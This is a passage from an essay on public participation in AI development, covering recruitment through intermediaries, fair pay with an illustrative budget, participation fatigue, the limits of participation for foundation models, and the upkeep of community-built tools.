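Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, a later paper by Kallina, Singh and Thomas Bohné, surveyed 130 practitioners about a system each had worked on. Twenty-eight per cent thought their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent involved the public in developing it, even though the public isn't hard to find. For people who were affected without being users, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve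 that group. These percentages are rough, because most respondents came from an online research panel. Better recruitment methods also won't change the minds of some managers. One interviewee who had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group found that managers would act "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

#### How an organisation comes to speak for a community

Suppose a university team wants to talk to claimants whom the welfare office has investigated. The team has no contacts and the office can't share names, so it approaches an advice charity. The only employee there with time to spare calls the dozen claimants she knows best, and eight of them come. They are probably more confident than most claimants and on better terms with the charity. The team reports that it worked with "the claimant community", and the next researcher who wants that community's opinion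 calls the same charity.

Twenty-two of the 37 projects recruited through organisations. The interviewees had good reasons for this, since a local group has contacts, knows the problem and has some of the community's trust. One interviewee said of approaching community members directly, "we just do not have any of the expertise needed". But this approach misses claimants who live far from any charity, who have quarrelled with the one they used, or who avoid anything that looks official for fear of losing their payments. It also misses organisations too short of staff to answer an email.

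Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, warns that educated, tech-savvy people end up dominating projects that claim to represent a wider community, because they are easier to reach. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, adds in its advice for companies, *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, that belonging to a group doesn't give anyone the authority to speak for it.

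Kim and colleagues' interviewees trusted long relationships most as a remedy. One described senior academics who maintain ties with several non-profits and match students to the non-profits' problems. Another had built a network with regular events, and organisations now bring their own proposals to it. This shifts some of the initiative to the community but still favours groups inside the network, so it works best alongside a method that doesn't depend on contacts. For example, the welfare office already writes to every claimant and could enclose an invitation in 1,000 letters picked at random, so the researchers would not need to see any names. If the people who reply disagree with the people the charity sent, the team will have found a difference it would have missed by consulting only one group.

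Kim and colleagues also want researchers to record whom they approached, through whom, and who refused, and have started a public database for this. Refusals are worth recording because a charity that says no may be overworked, or the university may have treated the charity's members badly before.

### Pay and effort

Participation is extractive if people supply data, knowledge or legitimacy and get neither influence nor a fair benefit in return. By this definition, labelling images for a decent wage is not extractive, and neither was the unpaid work of Masakhane's volunteers, because they ran the project and wanted the translations. A company is extractive if it consults a disabled customer for two hours without pay, changes nothing and mentions the meeting in a press release. Bondre's examples of extractive participation include data labelling and content moderation, which some companies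 present as community engagement although the workers, often in poorer countries, are badly paid.

Paying participants properly costs less than organisers may fear, but it is only part of the total cost. If the welfare office convenes 40 claimants for 24 hours each at $25 an hour, it will pay them $24,000. The other figures below are assumptions, based on splitting the 24 hours into eight evening sessions.

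| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 40 people × 24 hours × $25 | $24,000 |
| Travel | 40 people × 8 sessions × $15 | $4,800 |
| Childcare | 10 children × 24 hours × $20 | $4,800 |
| Interpreters | 2 people × 24 hours × $80 | $3,840 |
| One organiser for six months | 1,040 hours × $40 | $41,600 |
| Total | | $79,040 |

Participants' pay makes up about 30 per cent of the budget. Halving it would save only about 15 per cent of the budget, and the project would probably lose the people who most need to be there.

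Actual costs for AI projects are hard to find, but a few figures suggest the range. Snohomish County's assembly paid members $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington State's minimum wage. Kim and colleagues gave the AI researchers they interviewed $50 gift cards for an hour. The difference is uncomfortable, even though neither payment was meant as a wage. Climate Assembly UK, which was much larger than the welfare office's panel, had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members in 2020, or about £4,800 per member.

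Pay also affects who can take part. The organisers of the data annotation workshops described in *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) paid participants because relying on goodwill would have favoured people with time to spare. They also worried that unpaid work would reinforce a habit of self-sacrifice among human rights activists, especially women who already do most of the work at home. Some participants were surprised to be paid. The first workshop was unpaid because it was meant as an introduction, so people who couldn't give up an afternoon without pay may have dropped out then.

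Mushkani, who proposes credits for people whose contributions keep helping to detect faults in a system, acknowledges that payment can lead to coercion, gaming and inequity. A panel that earns $20 for each fault it reports will report a lot of trivial ones. A claimant who is behind on the rent may find it hard to turn down $600, or to criticise the office paying it. In some benefit systems, the $600 would also count as income and reduce her next benefit payment, so the welfare office should settle how the money will be treated before it sends out invitations.

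A fair return for participants can include more than money. The Montréal project described in *The urban right to AI* paid its participants and also gave them a defined role, workshops on how AI systems work, and access to the results. These additions are useful to people who want to keep questioning the city, but they don't replace pay.

#### When not to invite anyone

Partnership on AI advises companies against inviting the public to participate in some circumstances. If a product is harmful in itself, a company shouldn't ask the people it would harm to help improve it. If researchers have already documented a harm, the company should read their work and fix the problem rather than ask another group to describe it. People's safety shouldn't depend on whether they attend a meeting. Too many requests also lead to what Partnership on AI calls "participation fatigue". They take time from people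 who may be struggling to pay for food and housing, and can mean retelling an experience of poverty or assault to one team after another.

The advice about documented harms is easy to follow and would probably spare many people a wasted evening. The advice about harmful products is harder to apply because people disagree about which products are harmful. Partnership on AI cites constant surveillance through facial recognition as a threat to autonomy, but a Detroit councillor defended the technology on behalf of crime victims. If the police had decided on their own that it was too harmful to discuss with residents, they could also have bought it without discussing it. It seems better to ask people whether they want a system before asking how to improve it, and to skip the second question if they say no.

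Partnership on AI also notes in its guidance that participants may feel pressure to be positive. A company can reduce this pressure by stating in advance what it can change and what it will do with criticism. If it can't change anything, that is another good reason not to invite participants.

### Scale

Participation is harder to arrange for a general-purpose model than for one city's ranking tool, which twenty claimants can discuss in detail. The model isn't built for a particular city, and its makers don't know most of the uses people will find for it. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant to work for everyone.

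Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways in which developers collect outside input, including paid ratings of answers, public votes on principles, and "red teaming", where testers try to make a model misbehave. Most of these let people advise only on adjustments to an existing model. The researchers give two reasons for this. First, companies have little incentive to share control, since a partnership with an advocacy group can expose them to criticism and regulation, and they are often not legally liable for what happens when others use their models. Second, people's knowledge is mostly about particular situations. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but her experience is less helpful if a company asks whether a chatbot should put more weight on being respectful or on conveying clear intentions.

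A universal model's lack of local context seems a more fundamental problem than the incentives, because a law could change the incentives but couldn't supply the context. The problem would also apply to a model built by a university or an open-source community.

#### Layers between the model and the user

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation away from the model itself, which they call the foundation. The next layer up is the "subfloor", a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as medicine. The top layer is the "surface", the particular application that people use. Their medical example is a tool that writes the doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation.

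Such a tool has to understand many accents and dialects, and a single clinic has too few recordings to check whether it does. If 200 clinics each have two hours of speech in a rare dialect, none can do much alone, but together they have 400 hours, more than Te Hiku gathered for its first speech recogniser. In the proposal, patients' organisations would pool these recordings at the subfloor, use them to adapt a shared model, and design regular checks for known dangers, such as bias in how staff assess pain. Patients and staff at each clinic would then decide at the surface whether to use the tool, and individual patients could opt out.

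The subfloor can also put pressure on the model's maker. In another example, a journalists' union pools its members' rights and negotiates one licence with AI companies, which no reporter could do alone. In a third, cardholders would report wrongly declined payments to hotlines so that an industry standards body could spot patterns of discrimination.

All three cases are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with a specialist. They admit that an adapted model inherits faults from the one underneath it, that a subfloor covering a whole language might become as remote as the company it was supposed to balance, and that responsibility can get lost between the layers. If the tool drops a symptom from a patient's notes, the company can blame the patients' organisations for the adapted model, the organisations can blame the company for the original, and both can blame the clinic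 for relying on it. The proposal is still the most practical answer available, because it gives participants something definite to discuss and lets 200 clinics share the work. But it would need contracts that settle in advance who is responsible for which kind of mistake.

#### Whether there is time

Partnership on AI's *Purpose of the Guidelines* warns that competition between companies and between countries leads to hasty releases and may leave no room for meaningful engagement. Leading companies now release new models every few months, and sometimes within weeks of the last one. Suppose a panel reviewing a new model needs eight weeks to recruit members, eight to meet and four to write its report. If the company releases a model every six weeks, it will have released three more by the time the report is finished.

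An earlier white paper from Partnership on AI, which drew on nearly 70 interviews with practitioners and researchers, recommends setting aside time and money before development begins. A clinic choosing a note-taking tool can do that, but nobody can join before development begins on a model that its maker is already constantly revising. Participants can instead produce things that remain useful across versions, such as the repeatable tests in Mushkani's participation ledger. But a clinic can't indefinitely put off an update that fails those tests if the maker switches off the old model, and the tests cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

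*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes an attempt to write such criteria. The researchers asked communities what makes a picture of an object from their culture correct, for example one from Kerala in southern India, and turned the answers into scoring guides. The results suggest that community members can fill gaps in a model's knowledge of things that rarely appear in its training data. The work was detailed and everyone had to do it at the same time, so it would be hard to repeat for thousands of cultures. The researchers suggest a lighter version in which a language model drafts the guide and community members check it. This would save time, but people correcting a draft may not think of what it leaves out. With either method, the model's maker still decides whether to act on the scores.

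Another approach is to build the system itself from many people's contributions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, contacted 236 researchers and collected 61 small language models, each trained for its owner's purposes. They kept the 32 that did best on trial questions and combined them in 14 ways. Some methods send each question to the model that seems most likely to answer it well, some have the models criticise one another's answers, and some merge the models' internal settings.

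Across 15 tests, the best combinations beat ordinary models by up to 15 per cent. They also beat Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model more than twice the size of all 32 models combined. This weakens the assumption that only a single large developer can build a capable system, but the comparison models date mostly from 2024, so it doesn't show that contributors could match the best models of 2026.

Feng and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about participation. Every contributor was an academic who could already train a language model, and the team chose the tests used to decide which contributions to keep. Feng and colleagues say that contributors could withdraw their models. That would be easy if the system only passed questions to the models, but the three most successful methods retrain them together. The remaining models would probably keep some of what they learned from a model after it was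 withdrawn. The methods that work best may therefore give contributors the least control after they contribute.

Large-scale participation would also be expensive. Elmqvist and colleagues cite an argument that it would need infrastructure investment comparable to that which let commercial AI grow. At the welfare office's prices, 1,000 panels would cost about $79 million. Even with funding, it would take time to train organisers and build permanent institutions.

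### Upkeep

Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed had built algorithms that the non-profits no longer used. Some fell out of use because the project ended or the researchers moved to other universities. Others became useless when the non-profit changed how it collected data. One collaboration collapsed just before launch, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher later thought the non-profit's staff should have attended many more meetings, including the technical ones.

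Grants help to explain this pattern, because funders tend to pay for something new. One interviewee said "there's not a ton of funding available for maintenance of systems". Suppose a tool costs $100,000 to build and $15,000 a year to maintain. If a grant covers only the building work, the charity that inherits the tool has to find $75,000 over five years or let it decay.

No one knows how often projects end this way. Mushkani found that public records often omit the end dates of participatory projects, and that civic and humanitarian groups lose track of what they have learned because project cycles are short and funders change. Even his atlas may include projects that have stopped, because a project's web page can stay up for years after its last meeting.

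A new government can also drop the policy behind a project. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended consulting "diverse communities" when developing automated systems. It was never binding, and it disappeared from the White House website when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Anyone who had relied on it to justify funding needed a new justification. A law is harder to remove. One has kept Oakland's privacy commission in existence, though the commission has no staff.

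Projects that last usually have some support that doesn't depend on a single grant, though each kind has drawbacks. The Turing Way's volunteers kept its handbook going after its host withdrew the money, but volunteers would struggle to run an emergency service. Queer in AI has relied mainly on company sponsorship, which makes it harder to turn sponsors away. Te Hiku is a tribally owned radio station with its own daily work, so the organisation behind its language tools would exist without them. eBird, one of the 37 projects in Kim and colleagues' collection, has run since 2002 on sightings that birdwatchers send in. It also organises the birdwatchers' own records, which gives them a reason to return besides helping researchers.

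A project can end without having failed. BigScience finished on its planned date, and its members took their skills elsewhere. One of the non-profits in the interviews never used its algorithm day to day but still benefited from administrative work the researchers had done. An ending does harm when people have been told they will oversee a system and the meetings stop while the system is still in use. Those involved can guard against this by agreeing at the start who will pay for maintenance, who may retrain the system, and who can switch it off if the money for oversight runs out.

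Sharing the upkeep may be the most promising remedy. After a first success, one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees looked for other organisations with a similar problem and offered them the same system. If ten advice charities used one tool, the $15,000 a year would come to $1,500 each, and the tool could stay in use even if one of them changed its database. But the charities would need more meetings to agree on what it should do.
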